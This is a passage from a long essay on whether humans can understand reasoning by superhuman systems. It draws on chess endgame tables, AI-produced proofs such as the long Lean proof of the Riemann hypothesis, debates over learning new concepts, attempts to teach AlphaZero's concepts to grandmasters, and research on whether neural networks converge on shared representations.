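Chess endgames are a real case in which people have the complete truth and can't take it in. An endgame table gives the result and the best move for every position with a small number of pieces. The program that builds it works backward from checkmate. It lists every checkmate, then marks the positions where a player can give checkmate in one move as wins. Next it marks positions as losses if every legal move lets the opponent win. It repeats this process until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining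 positions are draws.

In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed such tables for positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. The tables take up about 140 terabytes, and some of the forced wins in them last more than 500 moves. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had already found one in 2006 in which a queen and knight need 517 perfect moves to force the decisive capture against a rook, bishop and knight. That count ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

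Grandmasters have had mixed success in playing the endings that the tables solve. In the late 1970s Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook, an ending that textbooks treated as routine, while a computer defended from a table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win in the fifty he was allowed. He studied the ending, tried again about two weeks later, and won the rook on exactly the fiftieth move.

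The ending of two bishops against a knight was more instructive. Most players had thought it was a draw because of a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops can always break up that defense, though the win may take 66 moves. Grandmaster John Nunn later studied the table and divided the win into stages that a strong player can learn, such as driving the knight out of one corner and stopping it from setting up again in another.

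Nobody has found anything like this in the longest wins. Tim Krabbé, who writes about chess, looked at wins of more than 200 moves that Lewis Stiller's programs had found, and thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the game the day before. For any move in the 517-move win, a player can look up in the table what happens after a different one, and the answer will always be correct. Those answers are all about kings and knights, so the reason is at most inexpressible in practice. But they don't give a player anything to use without the table.

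The tables also show that a short description doesn't always explain what it describes. The program that builds them is short, and so are the rules of chess, so all 140 terabytes have a very low Kolmogorov complexity. Someone could understand the program in an afternoon and still have no idea why the knight retreats on move 200. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, "logical depth", which is roughly how long a computer takes to produce something from its shortest description. The tables are deep by this measure, which looks like a better guide than Kolmogorov complexity to what defeated Browne.

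### The machine proofs of 2026

The proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 vary enormously in length. On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of spaces with infinitely many dimensions. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is, and the question was whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. One of Anthropic's internal models found a transformation that does not. The paper is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

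A month earlier, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem limits how much less often a quantum computer has to read its data than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. So a machine can find an argument that people had missed for years, and people can then follow it.

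The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers occur, was very different. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose, and only one of the files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

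A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 years of full-time work, to get through the proof. Ten seconds is not much for a line of advanced number theory. A computer can check the proof far faster. One independent checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas.

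De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had described this situation two months earlier in *After Math*. They distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones, which contain ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The distinction resembles Park's between proof and understanding. In the past, nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, so logical proofs were nearly always intelligible too. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs to be both, and they add that an inspiring argument with gaps can also slow a field down.

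The program committee of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each paper now needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. A video is an imperfect test of understanding, since people can learn to talk fluently about an argument they couldn't repair. But it gives some evidence that an author understands the proof, while a certificate from Lean shows only that the proof is correct.

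### Whether a shorter proof is easier to understand

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take 211 hours, or a little over five weeks full-time. Sernau's group shortened the proof by rewriting the argument, and very little of the reduction came from deleting unused material. Jay reports that volunteers had tried to delete such material automatically, but that they could remove at most about 8 percent of the code and their trimmed version never ran.

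Much of the original length, then, had nothing to do with the theorem. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted letting the proof grow to any length, since he could not produce anything readable anyway, and that he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. The length of a machine's first answer should therefore not be taken as a measure of how long its reason has to be. If the water system produced 17 million lines about the reservoir, the board should ask it for a rewrite before concluding that no human could follow.

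Sernau's group also posted a longer edition for people to read, with explanatory notes and a guide to the structure. Reading its roughly 300,000 lines would take 833 hours, four times as long as the compact edition. Programmers shorten a proof by packing several steps into one command and leaving out the landmarks that readers need to follow it.

Mathematicians' progress so far in understanding the proof also has little to do with its number of lines. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and summarizes it in three steps. The hypothesis is that certain points, the zeros of a function connected with the primes, all lie on a single vertical line. First, a long arithmetic argument shows that a particular sum over the primes stays below an upper bound. Next, analysis shows that a zero to the right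 of the line would make the sum exceed that bound, so there are no zeros there. Finally, a known symmetry pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps are standard, and all the difficulty is in the ceiling. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from several AI systems, reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the theorem but leaves the arithmetical bound unproved. Twelve days after the release, people could explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still relied on Lean for the ceiling itself.

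In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this work "digestion". He ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how far their digestion had gone, and put the Riemann proof last. He expected the proof to take some time to digest, though he thought it would help that mathematicians could ask Alpöge questions. Nothing so far suggests that they will fail. At first look, Tao thought the proof seemed to draw on well-developed areas of number theory, so its readers at least know where to start.

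A readable text can also mislead people about what a computer has checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier AI result, OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof that came with it. Someone could study the written proof and still not know why the checked one works. The board could be misled in the same way if a clear two-page summary and a verified calculation contained different arguments for draining the reservoir.

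### Strategies without human-sized steps

All of these cases assume that a long reason consists of steps small enough for a person to follow. Li denies that this always holds. He starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum heat a device gives off when it erases a bit of information. A thinker with limited power can therefore process only so much information in a single step, a limit Li calls B. A person understands a strategy by splitting it into steps that each fit within the human B. A superintelligence with far more power would have a larger B and could take steps too large for us. If its strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", meaning roughly that it has no shorter description, Li claims that no chain of human-sized steps leads to it, so people could check that the strategy wins but could never know why.

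The numbers don't support this. Li puts the power of human thought at about 20 watts, and at body temperature his formula then allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The seven-piece endgame tables contain about 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain that came near the physical limit could get through them millions of times in one second. Grandmasters can't, so they must be held back by a far tighter limit than heat, such as how many things a person can keep in mind at once. Li's argument doesn't show where that limit lies.

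The claim about chains is also doubtful. Suppose a strategy has no description shorter than a billion bits, and a person can take in a hundred bits at a time. The person could then take it in through a chain of about ten million steps. At ten seconds each, that takes about 28,000 hours, which is less than the first version of the Riemann proof. There is still a chain when a strategy is irreducible, though it is long. Elsewhere in the paper, Li explains how a thinker with a small B can build structures of any complexity by combining small parts, and he argues that every capable mind must work this way. If the superintelligence does too, its strategy already comes in parts.

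Li could answer that ten million steps are no use to someone who has forgotten the first by the time they reach the thousandth, and that understanding requires steps that mean something on their own, like the proverbs that players learn. That argument is better and doesn't need the physics, but it doesn't fit his measure, because the endgame tables are highly compressible (a short program generates them) and still contain wins that nobody can break down into such steps. Li's own example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Li says experts first took it for a mistake and later saw that it had decided the game, which suggests that they came to understand something about it.

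Whether people can follow a long reason therefore seems to depend on whether it has good places to stop. Within days of the release, readers had divided the 17-million-line proof into fourteen named parts. Players seem to have found no such parts in the 517-move win, though it would fit on a few sheets of paper.

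## Whether people can acquire concepts they lack

A reason can also be short and still be impossible for people to understand, because it depends on a concept that nobody has yet. If the water system's reason is like this, the board can follow it only if people can acquire the missing concept. Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that people don't learn new concepts, even though children and students seem to do so all the time.

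### Fodor's puzzle

*fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, retells one of Fodor's examples. A woman is learning the made-up word *miv* from a pack of cards. She is rewarded when she correctly picks out the miv cards and punished when she fails. She guesses what the miv cards have in common, tests the guess on the next few cards, and drops it if it doesn't work. Suppose she concludes that the miv cards are the red square ones. She could not have made that guess unless she could already think of a card as red and square, so she has learned what the word means using concepts she already had.

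Fodor thought that people could learn concepts only by testing guesses. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe how his conclusions became more extreme. They call a concept primitive if the thinker cannot define it in terms of other concepts. In 1975 Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new primitive, because the learner would already need the concept to guess it. Learners can combine concepts they have, but this doesn't expand what those concepts can express together. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program you write will let the language express something it couldn't before.

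In 1981 Fodor added that nearly every concept with a word of its own is primitive, since attempts to define such concepts keep failing. ("Prime number" is an exception, because mathematicians designed it to have a definition.) If he was right, people are born with the concept of a carburetor, or at least with a disposition to form it when some experience triggers it. He wrote then, "I am not convinced myself." But in 2008 he went further and denied that anyone could learn even a combination such as "green or triangular".

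Fodor's 1975 conclusion would already be a problem for the water board. If the system's reason depends on a primitive concept that people don't start with, no lesson could teach it, because the board members would need the concept to guess what the lesson meant. Deutsch's account of teaching faces the same objection, because he also thinks pupils learn by guessing. Fodor did allow that people might acquire a concept without learning it, for example through brain surgery or a bump on the head. So his argument would rule out teaching the board members the concept, but not giving it to them through Deutsch's implants.

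### Lucky guesses and chunks

Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that Fodor's argument wrongly assumes that anyone who does a thing must have the ability to do it. Someone might open a safe by spinning the dial at random without having the ability to open safes. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate guesses partly at random. If so, a learner could hit on the right guess by luck, find that it works, name it, and only then be able to think it at will. This seems to remove the circularity Fodor saw in learning "green or triangular". It doesn't obviously help with primitive concepts, because a random process still has to build its guesses out of something.

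Rule and Piantadosi make a different point, that learning can give a mind concepts its limited memory had kept it from expressing. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols in one thought, so it cannot express a concept made of six. If it combines three of the symbols under one name and the other three under another, it can form the larger concept by combining the two names. Fodor knew that practical limits could change in this way, but he thought they were irrelevant because he was asking about minds with unlimited resources. The board's members do have limited memories, so this kind of learning matters a great deal for them, though again it only builds on concepts they already have.

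Rule and Piantadosi's more ambitious argument would settle the matter if it worked. They assume that the mind is a computation and that concepts are therefore computations too. If human minds can carry out every possible computation, they can already express every possible concept. This is close to Deutsch's argument and has a similar gap. Rule and Piantadosi do say that they mean more than following rules mechanically, as the clerk would with the water system's program, since people can also analyze the systems they run. But people have analyzed fairly simple systems, which doesn't show that they could connect every computation to the rest of their knowledge. Until someone can use K to draw conclusions about rivers, it is hard to say that they have the concept.

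### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks people do learn new primitive concepts. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she points out that a modern chemist might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, and that nobody is born with the concepts of an element or an atomic number. Her most detailed case is how children come to understand numbers, which she sets out in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014).

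Babies can keep track of up to three objects by holding a mental symbol for each, but they have no symbol for how many there are. They can also judge roughly how large a set is, though not well enough to tell ten things from eleven. Toddlers learn words like "a" and "some" as well. Carey argues that none of this lets a child think of exactly seven things. On her account, children get there in roughly these steps:

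1. Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things. The words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
2. They learn that "one" means one, while still treating every other number word as meaning something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three", then "four". They do this by matching each word to a remembered example of a small set.
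3. They notice that when they count three things, they finish on "three", which is also their word for that many things.
4. They line up the two orders. Going one word further in the list corresponds to adding one thing to the set.
5. They conclude that this holds for the rest of the list they know, so "seven" means one more than "six".

After children first learn to recite the list of number words, they take another year and a half to two years to learn what the words mean. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The words start as placeholders that have an order but almost no meaning, and they get their meanings from their places in that order. She thinks "seven" is a new primitive, because the child does not define it out of earlier concepts. People who have no list of counting words, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of representing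 larger numbers exactly.

Carey found the same kind of inference in Alex, an African grey parrot. Irene Pepperberg had taught him to say how many things he saw, up to six, and to name the digits 1 to 6. She then taught him to name the digits 7 and 8, but never showed him which quantities the new digits stood for. She taught him only that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. The first time someone asked him to label a set of seven things, he used his word for seven. Carey calls this inference "wildly unwarranted", because 7 could have stood for any number above six.

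### Whether the child had the concept all along

The philosopher Georges Rey replied to Carey in *Innate and Learned* (2014) by distinguishing concepts that a person possesses, which have the potential to become manifest, from manifest concepts, which are available for thinking now. Rey accepts that bootstrapping may be how the concept of seven becomes manifest, but he denies that it gives the child anything new, because the child possessed the concept from the start.

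Carey answers that this is true but trivial, since nobody doubts that a child who ends up thinking about seven had the potential to do so. She concedes that Rey could be right about numbers in a more substantial way if babies turn out to have enough logic to define them. In 2012 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that learned what "one" to "ten" mean purely by combining concepts it started with, after trying more than 11,000 combinations. Carey objects that they gave the program powerful logical tools that nobody has found in toddlers. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke doubts Carey's account in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (2011) because of how children learn about whole numbers.

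Rey's distinction is less empty when applied to the water system, because the board would want to know whether people possess the concept of K in his sense, that is, whether some course of learning could make it available to them. Neither Rey nor Carey can tell the board, because we find out that people had the potential to acquire a concept only when somebody acquires it.

Carey's account makes borrowed words look more useful than they did when the only question was whether people could state a fact with them. An operator who can say "K" and read a K meter is in much the same position as a two-year-old who can recite numbers. A single label probably wouldn't help the operator understand K, because the child relied on the order of the number words and on matching the first few to sets she could already recognize. If the system supplied a whole family of terms and the relations among them,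 and some of the terms matched things engineers already measured, the engineers might gradually learn what the rest meant.

Rey also asks why a learner should arrive at the intended meaning when countless others fit the same examples. Carey replies that minds favor some meanings over others, and that psychologists can discover which. That works between a parent and a child because they favor similar meanings, but it might not work between a machine and a person. The system could show the engineers a hundred K days, and they could all see the same wrong pattern.

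### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) expected that people might lack the vocabulary for useful explanations of superhuman systems. They suggested that the systems might then have to teach people new concepts, using methods from tutoring software. The most direct attempt at something like this so far used chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published the final results in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

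AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play, using a neural network to judge the positions. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred in a position with lines it rejected. They searched the network's activations for a pattern, involving as few units as possible, that was consistently stronger along the preferred line (or consistently weaker, if the plan was meant to avoid something). They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept, found other positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and used those positions as puzzles.

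Before trying to teach the candidate concepts to people, Schut and colleagues tested whether another program could learn them. They looked for a pupil among earlier versions of AlphaZero, requiring one that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They trained the pupil on some of the puzzles, tested it on the others, and compared its results with those of a pupil that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, pupils played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

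They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network and compared how many independent directions the activations varied in. One late layer had 7,857 directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately using the directions from AlphaZero's games than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 of the original candidates survived both filters.

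Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Gain in puzzles |
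|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. The result is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If studying made no difference and a rise was as likely as a fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant, but they describe the study only as a proof of concept.

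The grandmasters also had no comparison group, unlike the pupil programs. They may have just learned to look for strange moves, regardless of the concept being taught. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it is less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas than with weaker players. Comparing the grandmasters with a group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have tested this better.

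It is also unclear how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where it tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved, which weakened the protection around Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. But anyone who plays chess can follow the explanation, which uses only ordinary things like bishops, pawns and a weakened king.

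Schut and colleagues similarly think the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles, such as not giving up a queen for lesser pieces. They admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that they may have failed to capture the idea in words. So a grandmaster might have picked up something that nobody has managed to describe, or might have learned a few surprising tricks, and we can't tell which from two puzzles out of four.

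The experiment could not have found a concept that neither people nor the pupil program could learn. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught, so they discarded any candidate that failed to help the pupil program. They also looked only for patterns of a simple mathematical form. These choices made sense for teaching, but success with the remaining concepts gives the water board little evidence about the discarded ones.

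The failures don't show much either. A grandmaster who did not improve on a concept had seen only four examples of it, in limited time, and could not ask AlphaZero why a different move was worse. Hofweber's incommunicability test allows any kind of help in teaching. Chess is also a favorable subject, because AlphaZero shares many concepts with the people it teaches. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, although the network had never seen a human game.

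### Move 37 and human Go

Schut and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game of its 2016 match with Lee Sedol, as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Go teachers had long discouraged this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. AlphaGo calculated that a human player would choose the move about one time in ten thousand.

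Go players already had every concept they needed to describe the move, including lines, territory and influence over the center. They had misjudged how much influence was worth compared with territory. Such a mistake can be very hard to notice, but correcting it doesn't require a new basic concept.

Professional players have learned a good deal from such programs since then. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge each one. The quality of play improved markedly after the machines arrived. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these were better than the new moves of the past. This is much stronger evidence that people learn from superhuman programs than results from four grandmasters, though it doesn't show what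 they learned. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, and openings are the easiest part to memorize. Someone who memorizes a machine's first thirty moves may not have acquired any of the concepts behind them.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Eye specialists had looked at photographs of the back of the eye for generations without being able to tell a person's sex from them, or knowing that it was possible. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could do it. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time.

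In a study published in 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to find out what such networks were using. They trained their own network, studied images that highlighted the parts of each photograph it relied on, and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up on a fresh set of photographs, and five of those held up again on another. In men's eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. Delavari's group then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand, and their scores rose substantially.

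Here the network could not produce explanations, but people still learned part of what it could do. The features involved length, branching and darkness, which anybody can understand. This may be partly because the researchers could only test guesses they could put into words. If the network also relied on something that fits no human concept, this method would have missed it, and the only sign would be that the network still did better than the people who had studied its features.

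The water board's engineers could try the same thing with K. They could compare K days with other days, list every difference they could think of, and test the list on new data. But they would have only the system's labels to tell them which days were K days. The ophthalmologists had medical records of each patient's sex, so the researchers could tell when the network was right and when a trainee was wrong.

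## How far learned representations match human concepts

The eye specialists could learn what the network had found because they already had the concepts for it. Whether K is likely to be equally learnable depends on how networks form their representations and whether different minds studying the same world tend to form the same ones.

### Representations that nobody designed

Engineers choose a network's layout, its training examples and how its error is measured, but not what its units will stand for. A network that is learning to forecast a river's height starts with random connections. After each batch of examples, the training program slightly strengthens or weakens each connection, whichever would reduce the error. After millions of rounds, some units may respond to melting snow because that improves the forecast, even though nobody programmed them to.

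Nothing in this procedure favors patterns that people would recognize. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to an image classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. But the network and the engineers are modeling the same river, and if there are only a few good ways to describe it, the network may well learn one that people already use.

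### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, set out a strong form of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divides it into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
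- A wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If balls bounce around in a box for long enough, tiny uncertainties grow until nobody can say where any ball is, and only quantities that never change, such as the number of balls and their total energy, remain predictable. The water supply of a town far downstream of a dam depends on how much water the dam releases and hardly at all on the path of each eddy, so any mind that forecasts the supply has good reason to keep track of the volume released.

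A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* accepted that useful summaries exist but doubted that there is only one set of them. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, the commenter noted, and we might be a "pre-0 culture" with respect to something a superintelligence has invented. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, though sometimes there was no such island.

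Wentworth replied that minds need not share all their concepts. For example, islanders near the equator may never form a concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are well separated, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. A machine could still have a natural concept that people lack. But people who lacked zero learned it, and outsiders eventually worked out what the navigators were doing, so these examples suggest that people could learn the machine's concept too.

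### When translation is guaranteed

The 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* wrote out proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticized the project's progress and methods. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved exactly when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden quantities. Each agent's quantity must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once you know it, seeing one observation doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can be sure of working out her quantity from Bob's, whatever his is, only if either observation alone is enough to determine hers.

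The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can work it out from either of two widely separated parts of the gas, and once you know it, knowing about the molecules in one part doesn't help you predict those in the other. Bob may never have thought of temperature, but his quantity must contain it because both parts have it in common. The bias of a loaded die fails the further condition because you can't work it out from a single roll. Bob could account for two rolls by using the first roll itself as his hidden quantity, and nobody could work out the bias from that.

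This guarantee would help the water board less than one might hope. Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but the system is valuable because it predicts the river better than the engineers do. The board could adopt the system's forecasts as its own, but Wentworth and Lorell note that a quantity of the right kind doesn't always exist. When one does, the theorem shows only that some mathematical function leads from Bob's quantity to Alice's, and that function might be too long for anyone to read.

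### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Experimental evidence also suggests that networks come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world.

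A vision model and a language model have no units in common, so Huh and colleagues compared how they arrange the same things:

1. Take about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and record the activations.
3. For each picture, list the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. Do the same for its caption.
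4. Count how many of the ten appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

The score is the share of a picture's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common, so a picture of a dam scores 0.6 if six of the ten match. The highest average for a vision model and a language model was 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbors in ten. Random lists drawn from the 1,024 pictures would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The result is far above chance but far below full agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open which of those matters more.

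Huh and colleagues put more weight on the trend. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more. Language models trained only on text arranged colors much as human vision does. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

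### What the tests of 2026 found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the size of networks can inflate measurements of their similarity. Networks with many units per layer look similar on some measures that compare all the distances between examples, even when their activations are random. Huh and colleagues had reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

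After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. The correlation between ability and the number of neighbors shared with vision models stayed at about 0.85. As language models improved, they agreed more with vision models about which things were close together, but not about how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

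*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models come to share relations among examples rather than distances. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between two models' lists of ten nearest neighbors collapses when the test uses many more pictures. Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), think this is at least partly because the test gets harder, just as two people might agree on the ten towns nearest to a dam but disagree on the ten nearest trees. When the lists grow in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stays roughly stable in several of the comparisons. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider the original hypothesis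 open.

Some of the similarity between models does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of very different sizes and found that untrained networks, with random connections, resembled one another more than trained ones did. Trained models agreed mostly in how they represented a problem before settling on an answer, and they agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The agreement about neighbors seems fairly secure, but its meaning is unsettled. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging to, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the agreement may be accidental correlation.

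A similarity score is also a poor way to find a single concept that humans lack. Suppose a network grouped days on the river exactly as engineers do, except that it also tracked K. The score, averaged over a thousand days, would hardly change, even though K might determine what happens to the reservoir in April.

### Whether convergence would include us

Nearly all these models learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, that researchers often try to build systems that think like people. Two models might therefore agree because both have learned the human view of the world. AlphaZero is better evidence, because it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. However, it also learned some that don't seem to appear in human games.

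The proposed causes of convergence would also apply to a superintelligence. If being good at more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations, the representations of two superintelligences should resemble each other more than those of today's models do. Whether they would also resemble ours depends on whether human concepts are already close to the best ones, and the history of physics suggests that they may not be. Newton's concepts worked very well until physicists measured things that were very small or very fast, which required quite different concepts. A machine's concepts might similarly grow more like ours until it was about as capable as we are, and less like ours after that, but nobody has data on machines well beyond human capability.

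Newton's concepts still work for dams and rivers, and people learned the concepts that replaced them. Similarly, if a superintelligence replaced our concepts with its own, ours might still be good approximations for most of its decisions, and people might be able to learn some of the new ones.

The water system's representations could diverge from ours without it being especially intelligent, because it is specialized and has done nothing for eight years except manage one river. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many different tasks, and say that a specialized system may find shortcuts that have little to do with the world in general.

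### Image features that people cannot see

Researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In a famous case, a network classified an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network was often responding to real patterns in the data, whereas most researchers had regarded these examples as evidence of a fault in the network.

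A feature of a picture is useful if it correlates with the correct label. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and *f*(*x*) measures some feature of picture *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the most damaging tiny change to every picture. Pointed ears are a robust feature, because no tiny change to a photograph removes them. A useful feature that such changes can reverse is non-robust.

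To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues did roughly the following:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and pick another label, say "cat".
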